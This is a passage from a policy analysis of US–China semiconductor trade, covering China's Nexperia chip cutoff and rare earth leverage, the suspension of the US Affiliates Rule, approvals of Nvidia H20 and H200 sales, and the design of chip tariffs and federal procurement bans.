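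Chinese buyers could bear even heavy duties. The Bernstein analysts whom 陳 cites pointed to an earlier case over polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, in which duties reached 57%. At that rate, an American analog chip whose price had fallen 52% since 2022 would still cost about a quarter less than it did then. The damage to American companies would also be modest. The chips under investigation made up 11.4% of the relevant revenue at Texas Instruments, which earned about 20% of its revenue in China. Bernstein expected the case to cost the company a low single-digit percentage at most.

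### Reputation

A cutoff could also lead foreign customers to avoid Chinese plants for years, though the evidence from 2026 is limited and mixed.

The clearest losses are at Nexperia's Chinese business, where people in the industry think competitors have taken some of its customers. SMIC's foreign sales also fell, from about $329 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $293 million a year later, even though its total revenue grew by a third. Most of the drop came from Europe and the rest of Asia, where sales fell from about $71 million to $45 million. Customers may have become more wary of China after the Nexperia dispute, but the sums are small enough that one or two buyers could account for the change. Zhao's explanation, that SMIC gave more of its capacity to Chinese customers, fits the figures equally well. Chinese customers' share of SMIC's sales had already reached 90% by the second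 quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

Other buyers shifted towards Chinese chipmakers in 2026, including some that needed display-driver and image-sensor chips. Getting chips made mattered more to these buyers, at least, than the Nexperia cutoff did.

The damage may be slow to appear. Foundries outside China were close to full in 2026, so buyers who wanted to leave often could not find another supplier. A carmaker may also wait for its next model before dropping a supplier. So far, the reputational harm seems to have fallen mainly on the company at the centre of the dispute. A cutoff that covered many Chinese suppliers would be harder for buyers to dismiss as one company's problem.

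### General and narrow cutoffs

A general embargo would bring all these losses at once and unite the governments best placed to retaliate. The Netherlands and Japan have commercial reasons to resist the MATCH Act, since their toolmakers earn a great deal in China. If Beijing stopped supplying chips to Dutch and Japanese factories, those governments would have much more reason to join an American equipment ban. Beijing would be risking its chip industry's growth to change rules that the industry is already trying to work around.

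A narrow cutoff avoids most of this, as the Nexperia case shows. Dongguan accounted for 70% of Nexperia's shipments. If those shipments brought in the same share of revenue, they were worth about $4 million a day, and the exports among them were worth less. Honda alone appears to have lost about $35 million a day. Beijing also limited the harm to other countries by exempting "compliant exports for civilian use", according to WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025).

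Such a threat is believable because carrying it out would cost China little. Beijing could keep up a $4 million-a-day cutoff for a year and lose less than $1.5 billion in sales, a small fraction of the $30 billion value it placed on relief in the earlier hypothetical. A government can also present a narrow measure as a response to one company's or country's conduct, which gives others less reason to retaliate.

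China can put pressure on a single country without withholding anything. *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China used its anti-dumping law to impose cash deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chip factories use. Chinese factories that buy the chemical from Japan will bear part of the cost, but the measure covers only one product from one country, so the losses on both sides are limited.

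The same limits reduce what China can win with a narrow cutoff. Honda expected chip shortages to cost it nearly $1 billion. Ten such losses would total nearly $10 billion, about a fifth of what Washington's AI chip control was worth in the hypothetical, and many of them would fall on Japanese and European companies. Buyers can also switch suppliers more easily when only one has stopped delivering, since in a general embargo they would all be competing for the same spare capacity. The order that the Dutch government suspended was worth little to the government by then.

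An embargo on the United States alone would target the government that sets the controls and put only about $6 million a day in direct exports at stake. But most Chinese chips reach the United States inside components from elsewhere, so Beijing would also have to restrict sales to Mexico, Malaysia and other countries where factories assemble goods for the American market. Each added country would increase the pressure on Washington, but China would lose more sales and give another government a reason to retaliate.

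## Whether mature-node supply has won relief from AI chip controls

Washington has relaxed several technology controls on China since mid-2025. It announced only one of these changes, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, while a Chinese cutoff of mature-node chips was at its height, weeks after Beijing blocked Nexperia's exports. Beijing was then also threatening to restrict rare earths, and officials on both sides tied the suspension to rare earths.

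### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List used to cover a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them by name. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying American goods through it. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS had to keep issuing new rules to cover these subsidiaries.

From 29 September 2025 the restrictions applied automatically to any company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly. A firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was therefore covered. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and were liable even for unintentional violations. They could apply for a licence, but BIS (2025) says it generally reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

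Caixin Global (2025) put the number of Chinese firms affected at nearly 20,000, but BIS expected a one-year suspension to save only 245 licence applications, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. Many of the 20,000 presumably bought few American goods, and some exporters would have stopped selling to them instead of applying for a licence.

The rule applied to Nexperia because of its Chinese owner, Wingtech. Nexperia's suppliers now needed a licence to send it American equipment, software or technology, but Nexperia could still sell chips.

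The Affiliates Rule affects AI chips only indirectly. Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced accelerators to any buyer in China, whoever owned it. The rule had more effect on sales of chipmaking machines, spare parts and software, which a listed chipmaker might otherwise obtain through a subsidiary. Suspending it left the limits on accelerators unchanged but reopened a way round some of the controls on making them.

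The suspension began on 10 November 2025, after the rule had been in force for 42 days. Although the suspension came from a deal with China, it applies to affiliates of listed companies from every country (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

### What the two governments said they had agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Each government published its own account: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), and a statement by MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry. The two differ most on chips and metals:

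| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | China will take "appropriate measures" to resume trade from its Chinese plants | Not named, though the text mentions "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |
| Rare earth controls of 9 October 2025 | China will suspend them worldwide | China will suspend them for one year |
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | China will issue general licences for American users and their suppliers | Not mentioned |
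| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | China will end them | Not mentioned |
| Affiliates Rule | The US will suspend it for one year | The US will suspend it for one year |
| AI accelerators | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The White House document lists Nexperia's chips among China's commitments, which shows that Washington wanted them to flow again, but it does not show what, if anything, Washington gave in return. MOFCOM is more specific about the exchanges. It puts the Affiliates Rule and the rare earth controls of 9 October in the same numbered item, and mentions "individual cases" only near the end, alongside fentanyl and farm trade.

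China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although Beijing did not mention this in its statement on the truce. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to new American controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. Washington still has those controls in place, so Beijing's most direct use of minerals against the AI chip controls failed to remove them.

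The investigations put a different kind of pressure on Washington by threatening American companies' sales in China. In the analog chip case, Chinese officials demanded detailed commercial data from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Onsemi and Broadcom, according to TechInsights' *Will China's Export Controls on Nexperia Spark a New Front* (2025).

### The suspensions in December 2026

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that it would continue until 10 January 2027 while the two sides explored a "bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both governments then renewed their own measures, most of which Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, lists:

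| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | Suspended until 9 January 2027 |
| China's rare earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's port fees on US-linked ships | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's restrictions on trade with 27 US organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
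| China's additional 24% tariff on US goods | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the suspension never covered the last of these. China's earlier rare earth controls, from April 2025, also appear to have stayed in place, though the White House expected general licences to ease them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports an extension only for the October controls.

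The table omits Nexperia because Beijing, according to MOFCOM, grants exemptions for civilian exports rather than suspending its export control for a fixed period. Beijing could therefore tighten supply again by approving fewer exemptions.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) only delays the Affiliates Rule. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again in January and cover Nexperia as long as Wingtech owns at least half of the company.

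### Rare earths or Nexperia's chips

Between the announcement of the Affiliates Rule and the truce, Beijing blocked Nexperia's exports on 4 October and announced much wider rare earth controls on 9 October. Either step could have persuaded Washington to suspend the rule.

Bessent said the United States was suspending the rule "in return for" a suspension of China's rare earth licensing regime, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions risks. In an interview a week earlier, he had called that regime "unworkable and unacceptable" and said the United States was considering how to respond if talks failed (transcribed in Geopolitechs, 2025, *Rare Earth, Software, and Nexperia*). He did not mention Nexperia.

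Chinese statements fit this account. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, a business group, described the rare earth controls as a countermeasure to the "50% rule", while China's commerce minister raised Nexperia with his Dutch and European counterparts.

Analysts who disagree about China's leverage both link the pause in the Affiliates Rule to rare earths. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects China's power over rare earths to fade but credits it with securing the pause. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, warns that a larger Chinese share of mature-node chips could severely weaken US export controls. But Tan also describes the truce as an exchange in which Washington delayed the rule and cut tariffs, while China paused its rare earth controls and promised action on fentanyl.

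China had also won relief earlier by restricting rare earths, without using mature-node chips as leverage. In spring 2025, it delayed export licences for rare earths and magnets until American manufacturers began to shut down operations, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The two governments reached a new agreement in London in June, and BIS dropped its licence requirement on chip-design software in July, three months before the Nexperia cutoff.

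Rare earths give China more leverage than mature-node chips, mainly because buyers have fewer substitutes. China has about 70% of the world's rare earth mining and 90% of its processing, by Kharon's figures, compared with about a third of mature-node chip production. Volkswagen found other suppliers for Nexperia's parts within weeks. Camba points out that some rare earth buyers have stockpiles, including Hyundai and Kia, which hold about a year's supply. New mines and refineries in allied countries could also reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s. But he expects slower progress on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which other countries depend almost entirely on China to process.

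The October rare earth controls also reached much further than the Nexperia measure, which covered one company's exports from China. According to Rhodium Group, the controls could have curtailed rare earth sales to foreign magnet and chip makers that did not meet Beijing's requirements on end users. The newsletter Programmable Mutter describes them as a claim to power over the whole chip supply chain, because chips use rare earths processed in China. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese officials have had difficulty checking how foreign companies use the materials, so Beijing might have struggled to enforce that claim.

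A narrow chip cutoff costs China less than rare earth controls do. China exports about $9 million of rare earths and rare earth magnets a day, while all of Nexperia's shipments from Dongguan were worth about $4 million. A chip cutoff as far-reaching as the rare earth controls would cost China far more.

Rare earth controls also have costs inside China. Camba reports that the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, a magnet material, rose by about 40% in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. He argues that traders hold back stock when they expect shortages, so Chinese magnet makers pay more too, even though an export ban would normally leave more material for domestic buyers.

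Nexperia may still have added some pressure. Honda began cutting production in North America three days before the Busan meeting, and the White House thought the chips important enough to name. But rare earths alone had been enough in June, and the threat in October was wider. Washington also gave up little, because it suspended a month-old rule and kept its limits on accelerators. At most, the evidence supports a small contribution by mature-node supply to a concession that Washington would probably have made anyway.

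If Camba is right that China's rare earth leverage will weaken as other countries build refineries, Beijing may have more reason to use mature-node chips as leverage in the 2030s.

### Why Washington allowed sales of the H20

The H20 is the clearest case of Washington trading an AI chip control for Chinese supplies. The United States began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025 and promised in July to grant them. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, according to Malay Mail (2025).

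In June, Bessent denied that the rare earth agreement was a "quid pro quo" and cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was being tough. But in July he called the same restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He may have been describing the original plan or presenting a reversal as if it had been planned. In a letter, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) took both officials at their word and objected that such trades damage the credibility of export controls.

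Officials also argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent said the administration did not want Huawei's products to become the standard in emerging markets (Fortune, 2025). Company lobbying probably also played a role, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the July announcement. The 15% share of revenue is a weaker explanation for the policy change because it emerged in August, after the promise of licences.

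All of these motives could have applied at once. None involves mature-node chips, and the Nexperia cutoff cannot have contributed because Beijing had not yet blocked the company's exports.

### Why Washington allowed sales of the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of the more powerful H200, but not the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. He said the decision would protect national security, create American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI. According to The Express Tribune (2025), officials saw it as a compromise between selling China the latest chips and banning all sales, which they feared would help Huawei. BIS changed its licensing policy in January.

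David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had backed the H200 sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market. Within days he said China had seen through the strategy and was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

Rare earths are a plausible rival explanation for the H200 approval. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* reports that Chinese controls on them had temporarily paralysed some American factories and forced Trump to cut tariffs. CEPA presents access to advanced chips as part of what the United States gave in exchange for a pause in those controls. Neither government's account of the truce mentions the H200. However, AsiaOne says Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, so they may have reached an unpublished understanding. AsiaOne also credits months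 of lobbying by Huang.

Tariff revenue looks like a minor motive. Even if the 25% tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised only about $600 million.

The administration's later conduct suggests that domestic motives mattered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list these chips as approved but not shipped. In the months before November 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Beijing was restricting imports of the H200,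 so an administration merely giving in to Chinese pressure would have had little reason to hurry.

No official quoted in these reports linked the H200 to mature-node chips. Beijing had begun exempting Nexperia's exports a month before Trump's announcement, which makes a direct exchange even less likely.

The full record of changes since mid-2025 looks like this:

| US control | Change | Main explanations |
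|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | BIS dropped the licence requirement in July 2025 | Rare earth magnets |
| H20 | Washington allowed sales again in summer 2025 | Magnets, market share, lobbying |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended from November 2025 | Rare earths, with Nexperia a possible minor factor |
| H200 and similar chips | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | Market share, lobbying, possibly rare earths |
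| Blackwell and newer chips | Not relaxed | |
| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment | Not relaxed | |
| Sales to some third countries and remote access | Tightened in November 2026 | |

### Whether older chips can supply the missing computing power

China could also try to offset the controls by using mature-node chips in place of the accelerators it cannot buy, but this would be hard. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre graphics chip has about 8 billion transistors, while its H200 has 80 billion. A Chinese company would need about ten of the older chips to match the transistor count of one H200, and would lose time and energy moving data between them.

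Camba acknowledges that China leads in energy, so its companies may be able to run inefficient chips that would be too expensive elsewhere. But he reports that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs, and that Chinese companies need thousands of extra processors just to maintain their previous performance.

Chinese companies have also resorted to smuggling to get American chips. Camba cites a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Those chips provided only 6% to 10% of China's AI computing capacity. Companies would have little reason to risk smuggling if ordinary 28-nanometre chips could replace advanced ones.

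China's best domestic accelerators use 7-nanometre technology, which is well beyond the mature nodes.

### Whether fear of retaliation has deterred new controls

There is good evidence that Washington has held back measures to avoid provoking Beijing. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough moves on China during trade talks, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). Reuters could not immediately verify this.

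After the Busan truce, the administration shelved several more measures, as The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported in early 2026. They included a ban on China Telecom's American operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centres and a ban on sales of TP-Link routers. Senior officials told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia".

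Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official quoted in The Standard, did not expect new export controls before Trump's planned visit to Beijing, because the Chinese had made clear that stable relations meant no more controls. She thought Beijing's leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

Most of the shelved measures would have restricted Chinese products and companies in the United States, so shelving them is only indirect evidence of relief from AI chip controls. Washington has still tightened export controls when it wanted to. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule two months after the reported order to avoid tough moves, and added 16 more organisations based in China to the Entity List in October 2025. Its November 2026 rule on third countries and remote access took effect nine days after the truce was originally due to expire, when the truce had already been extended.

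Mature-node supply may still deter a harsher measure, such as a ban on servicing SMIC's machines. The Nexperia dispute showed that Beijing would withhold chips when provoked, and officials drafting such a ban would have to consider that. So far, though, the officials and analysts who explain Washington's restraint attribute it to rare earths and the wish for a trade deal.

### Chinese-made parts in AI servers

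China's mature-node supply could also affect AI computing directly, because accelerators depend on mature-node power regulators and other supporting chips. Cutting off these parts could slow the construction of American data centres and narrow the American lead, though it would not add to China's own computing power.

There appears to be no published count of how many of these parts come from China. The Commerce Department's survey included computer hardware companies, but its headline figures do not separate AI servers from other products. If PRC-based foundries made 2.8% of the parts, as in the survey as a whole, and an accelerator needed 50 of them, the chance that at least one was Chinese-made would be about 76%. That assumes the parts come from independent sources, which seems unrealistic given the survey's findings. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on which suppliers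 the server makers use.

A Chinese-made part in a server would not show that the server maker depended on China, because companies outside China, including Wolfspeed and Vanguard, have growing sales of parts for AI data centres. But some parts from foreign chipmakers may pass through Chinese packaging plants, as Nexperia's did, and Beijing could block those parts.

Server makers would also be well placed to compete for replacement parts. If an accelerator needed 50 supporting parts at $1 each, paying ten times the normal price would add $450 to the cost of a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Few makers of cars or washing machines could match such bids. With foundries already close to full in 2026, higher bids would mostly move existing parts from one buyer to another, so a cutoff might leave carmakers short before it stopped many AI servers. Server makers would still have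 to qualify replacements for parts designed into a particular server.

The shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment do not establish whether mature-node supply has won relief from AI chip controls. According to The Standard's sources, the restrictions were meant to prevent data theft and sabotage. David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". Diodes and simple power transistors cannot be controlled remotely, so the concern with these parts is whether Beijing could withhold them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, came closer to that concern when he said that Washington was letting Beijing gain new leverage in data centres and AI, but he did not identify any parts that American companies could not buy elsewhere.

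## Whether tariffs, procurement bans and subsidies reduce the dependence

In December 2025 the United States found that China's conduct in the chip industry justified new tariffs, but set them at 0% until June 2027. It also plans to stop federal agencies from buying products that contain certain Chinese chips, and it subsidises new factories at home. Most of these measures concern where chips are fabricated. Nexperia's customers lost their supply because of where the company packaged its chips and who owned it, and few of the measures address either.

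### The Section 301 case

The US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade office, opened the case on 23 December 2024. It covered mature-node chips used in cars, weapons, medical devices, power grids and other critical products, as well as silicon carbide wafers. USTR received 26 written comments and held a public hearing on 11 March 2025. Beijing declined its request for consultations.

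A year after opening the case, USTR ruled that China's conduct was unreasonable. It objected first to the state's control over companies. It counted more than 300 qualitative and 170 quantitative targets in Chinese plans for the industry and said firms had little freedom to ignore them, though firms have missed some of the most important targets.

USTR also found that China expands without regard to market forces and takes business that foreign companies would otherwise win. Its third ground was that China creates dependence and then exploits it, citing China's restrictions on gallium, germanium, antimony and other minerals. The notice does not mention Nexperia, although Beijing had blocked the company's exports less than three months earlier.

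Section 301 also requires a burden on American commerce. USTR found that Chinese expansion takes sales and investment away from American chipmakers, and that dependence on Chinese supply exposes the wider economy to disruption and coercion. By making Chinese chips more expensive, a tariff immediately helps American chipmakers and raises costs for companies that use the chips. Those companies become less exposed only if they find other suppliers.

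### A tariff of 0%

USTR must announce the new tariff's rate at least 30 days before it takes effect on 23 June 2027. The new tariff will be added to an existing 50% tariff. The existing tariff began at 25% in 2018, after a case about forced technology transfer, and the Biden administration's increase to 50% took effect in January 2025, according to *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Both tariffs cover the same 18 product categories, including raw silicon, diodes, processors and memory. None of the categories refers to a process node, so the tariffs apply to advanced chips too.

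The law firm Sheppard Mullin sees the tariff delay as a bargaining tool, since the president can set the rate higher or lower depending on how trade talks go. The Congressional Research Service also links the delay to the search for a trade deal. Leaving the rate unset keeps the threat in place and costs American buyers nothing while talks continue.

The delay can also be read as a sign of weakness. USTR concluded that China's conduct was harming the United States, but set the tariff at 0% for 18 months. This avoided disturbing the trade truce, under which China had suspended its new rare earth controls. On this reading, China's control over rare earths is protecting its chip industry from tariffs. The two explanations could both be true, because a government can keep a threat in reserve and also fear the consequences of carrying it out.

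The delay might also have been meant to give buyers time to switch suppliers. It lasts 18 months, and McKinsey's figures imply that switching to another chip manufacturer takes at least 16. But buyers can't tell whether switching will save them money until they know the tariff rate, and 30 days' notice of the rate is far too little time to qualify a replacement.

### Why a tariff on loose chips misses most of the trade

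A tariff on chips does not apply to chips imported inside other products. If a Chinese factory makes a diode and a company in Mexico solders it into a control unit for a carmaker in Michigan, American customs officers charge whatever duty applies to Mexican control units and nothing for the diode.

Rhodium Group concluded in 2024 that a tariff on chips alone would do little to discourage American firms from using Chinese ones, because most chips enter the country inside electronic components. Such a tariff could even encourage companies to assemble electronics abroad, because an American factory that imports a Chinese diode pays the 50% tariff while a Mexican competitor using the same diode avoids it.

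The tariff can also miss chips made in Chinese foundries, because American customs rulings have generally treated packaging as the step that determines a chip's country of origin. A chip fabricated by SMIC and packaged in Malaysia could enter as a Malaysian product, while a Nexperia diode made in Hamburg and packaged in Dongguan would count as Chinese. For chips imported separately, the tariff is therefore better suited to reducing dependence on Chinese packaging than on Chinese foundries.

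The United States imported about $2.1 billion of loose chips from China in 2024, so a 50% tariff on the same imports would cost importers about $1 billion a year, and each further 10 percentage points would add $210 million. A 50% tariff is also far larger than the 10% discount that Chinese foundries typically offer. Buyers who still pay the tariff probably have few alternatives or care little about the price of such cheap parts, so a higher rate may not make them switch suppliers.

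There appears to be no published estimate of how the increase to 50% has affected chip imports. The record of the 25% tariff is not encouraging. Six years after it began, China still supplied 34% of US chip imports by number.

### Tariffs on the chips inside products

The obvious remedy is a tariff on chips inside finished goods, which the Congressional Research Service lists among Congress's options. Rhodium Group names two existing laws that could support such a tariff. One is Section 301, and the other is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds after an investigation of up to 270 days. Section 232 tariffs can last indefinitely, while Section 301 tariffs lapse after four years unless someone asks for them to continue.

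The design of the tariff makes a large difference. In a hypothetical example, an imported control unit costs $200 and contains $20 worth of chips, of which $1 worth are Chinese:

| Tariff | Duty on the unit | What the importer must know |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on Chinese chips imported separately | None | Nothing about the chips inside |
| 50% on the value of the Chinese chips inside | $0.50 | The origin of every chip and the value of the Chinese ones |
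| 25% on the value of all the chips inside | $5 | The value of the chips, but not their origin |
| 25% on the whole unit if it contains a Chinese chip | $50 | Whether any chip is Chinese |

A tariff on the value of the Chinese chips would be fair but weak. S&P Global Mobility estimates that a car contains $500 worth of chips, and the Commerce Department survey found that 1.3% of chips by value come from PRC-based foundries. By these figures, the average car has about $6.50 worth of Chinese-made chips, so a 50% tariff would add $3.25 to its cost. A carmaker would redesign and requalify a part to save that much per car only if the part went into a very large number of cars.

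A tariff on the whole value of a product would give manufacturers a strong reason to remove Chinese chips, but even one cheap Chinese diode would trigger it. In the survey, products that contained or probably contained a chip from a PRC-based foundry made up 66% of sales. Congress could exempt products in which Chinese chips make up less than, say, 5% of the total chip value, but that would exempt most products because the average share is low.

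Either tariff requires importers to know who made their chips, but 44% of the surveyed companies could not tell whether they used PRC-based foundries. An importer could declare that it knew of no Chinese chips, and customs officers would have trouble checking because many chips carry no visible sign of their maker. A tariff on all chips avoids this problem but does not favour suppliers outside China.

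### The planned Section 232 tariffs

The Trump administration has moved towards taxing chips by where they are made, without singling out China. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including H200s passing through the United States on their way to China. Chips for American data centres are exempt. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration was due to review that exemption by 1 July but had not published the review by late August. The tariff has little direct effect on mature-node chips.

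A broader tariff may follow. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariff and that others should expect to pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* describes a reported plan to include finished electronics. That would cover some of the chips inside them, which a tariff on loose chips misses.

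The plan addresses a shortage of fabrication in the United States. It would do less to reduce dependence on Chinese packaging, because unless the rules prevented it, a chipmaker could earn an exemption by building an American wafer factory and still send its wafers to China for packaging. The plan would also tax chips from Taiwan, Japan and Europe, which make many of the alternatives to Chinese parts. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who warn that the plan would raise costs and might distort investment. Those analysts have an interest in opposing the tariffs, but American buyers would still face the higher costs they describe.

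### The excess-capacity tariffs of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China, had built more manufacturing capacity than markets justified. It had named semiconductors, among other industries, when it began the investigation (*USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors*, 2026). China called overcapacity "a false issue" (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*).

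Under a US proposal, most Chinese goods would face a tariff of up to 20%, some would face up to 10%, and others would be exempt. The proposal is not in effect, and comments are open until 5 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The 20% includes a 12.5% tariff that Washington imposed in July over forced labour, so the increase would be 7.5 percentage points. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) reports that the total on some goods would exceed 40% because the new tariff would be added to some older ones.

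These tariffs would do little to reduce dependence on Chinese chips. A product's rate depends on the country it comes from, whatever chips it contains, so a television assembled in Malaysia with Chinese chips would face the Malaysian rate of up to 18%. That maximum is only two points below China's, which gives manufacturers little reason to move assembly out of China. Goods from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union would face up to 15%.

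The proposal may also limit what Washington can do in June 2027. In the trade truce, the Trump administration promised to cap new tariffs on China at a total of 20%, according to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (2026). If the chip tariff counts towards that total, the excess-capacity tariff would leave no room to raise it. Washington would then have to keep the chip tariff at 0%, break its promise or negotiate an exception.

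### Whether Section 301 tariffs have met their aims

Scott Kennedy and Claire Reade argue in the same CSIS analysis that high tariffs have not delivered the economic and security benefits the administration promised. The US goods trade deficit with China fell from $297.1 billion in 2024 to $202.7 billion in 2025, but the deficit with other countries grew and the overall deficit did not shrink. US exports to China fell by 35.2%. Manufacturing employment kept declining, despite announcements of large new factories.

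Kennedy and Reade call the drop in imports from China "more artificial than real", because Chinese companies have expanded their trade and investment in Southeast Asia. They don't know how much of this is rerouting and how much is manufacturing in those countries. The distinction may not matter much for dependence on chips, because a factory that moves from Shenzhen to Vietnam reduces recorded imports from China but can keep buying the same Chinese chips.

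Kennedy and Reade criticize tariffs in general, and most of the figures reflect tariffs imposed under other laws as well as Section 301, so their criticism does not show that a well-designed chip tariff would fail. Their warning about allies is more directly relevant, because most mature-node capacity outside China is in countries whose goods Washington is also taxing. They report that these countries now doubt American interest in working with them against Chinese trade practices. In *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, also for CSIS, Gundermann (2026) expects the tariffs proposed in November to hurt efforts to solve global excess capacity.

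### The federal procurement ban

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. The law names SMIC and two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, a law firm's alert. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and the government can add companies with ties to the Chinese state.

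In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a draft of how the ban would work. The council does not appear to have issued a final version. Under the draft, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products before it bids, then certify that none is banned. It can search suppliers' websites or ask the suppliers. If it later discovers a banned chip, it must tell the government within 72 hours, though the law would allow up to 60 days.

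The draft has several exceptions. Agencies may keep equipment they already own and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until December 2028. Agencies can also grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no acceptable product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm national security.

The procurement ban mainly addresses tracing and fabrication. It gives suppliers throughout the supply chain a commercial reason to find out where their chips come from, which no chip tariff in force does. Companies that sell the same product to everyone are also unlikely to keep a separate design for the government, so the effect could spread to the wider market. But the ban would not have covered Nexperia's parts unless the government had added the company to the list.

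The procurement ban's weakness is its standard of proof. The council decided against requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, partly because of the cost. It estimates that 229,500 subcontractors and suppliers will have to make inquiries, at a combined cost of $87.2 million a year. That is about $380 each, which would not pay for much investigation of a product with hundreds of chips. Many firms will presumably just repeat their suppliers' assurances.

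The FAR Council estimates that the procurement ban will cost companies and the government a total of $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first. This may be too low. The council assumes that 2,295 companies will find banned chips, and describes them as 5% of all the contractors and suppliers that must check for such chips. But 2,295 is 5% of the 45,900 main contractors alone, and 5% of the whole group would be nearly 13,800.

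Even 5% looks low compared with the Commerce Department's survey, in which 38% of companies knew they used chips from PRC-based foundries. If 38% of the main contractors had to replace parts, at the council's average cost per company, the first-year total for replacements and redesigns would rise from $267 million to about $2 billion. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because the survey covered more foundries than the ban names and many contractors sell simpler products than the companies surveyed.

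The ban has produced no measurable result yet.

### Subsidies for mature-node plants

Tariffs and bans can discourage buyers from using Chinese chips, but buyers still need another source. Rhodium Group argues that restrictions have to match the capacity available elsewhere, at the right nodes and on the right timetable.

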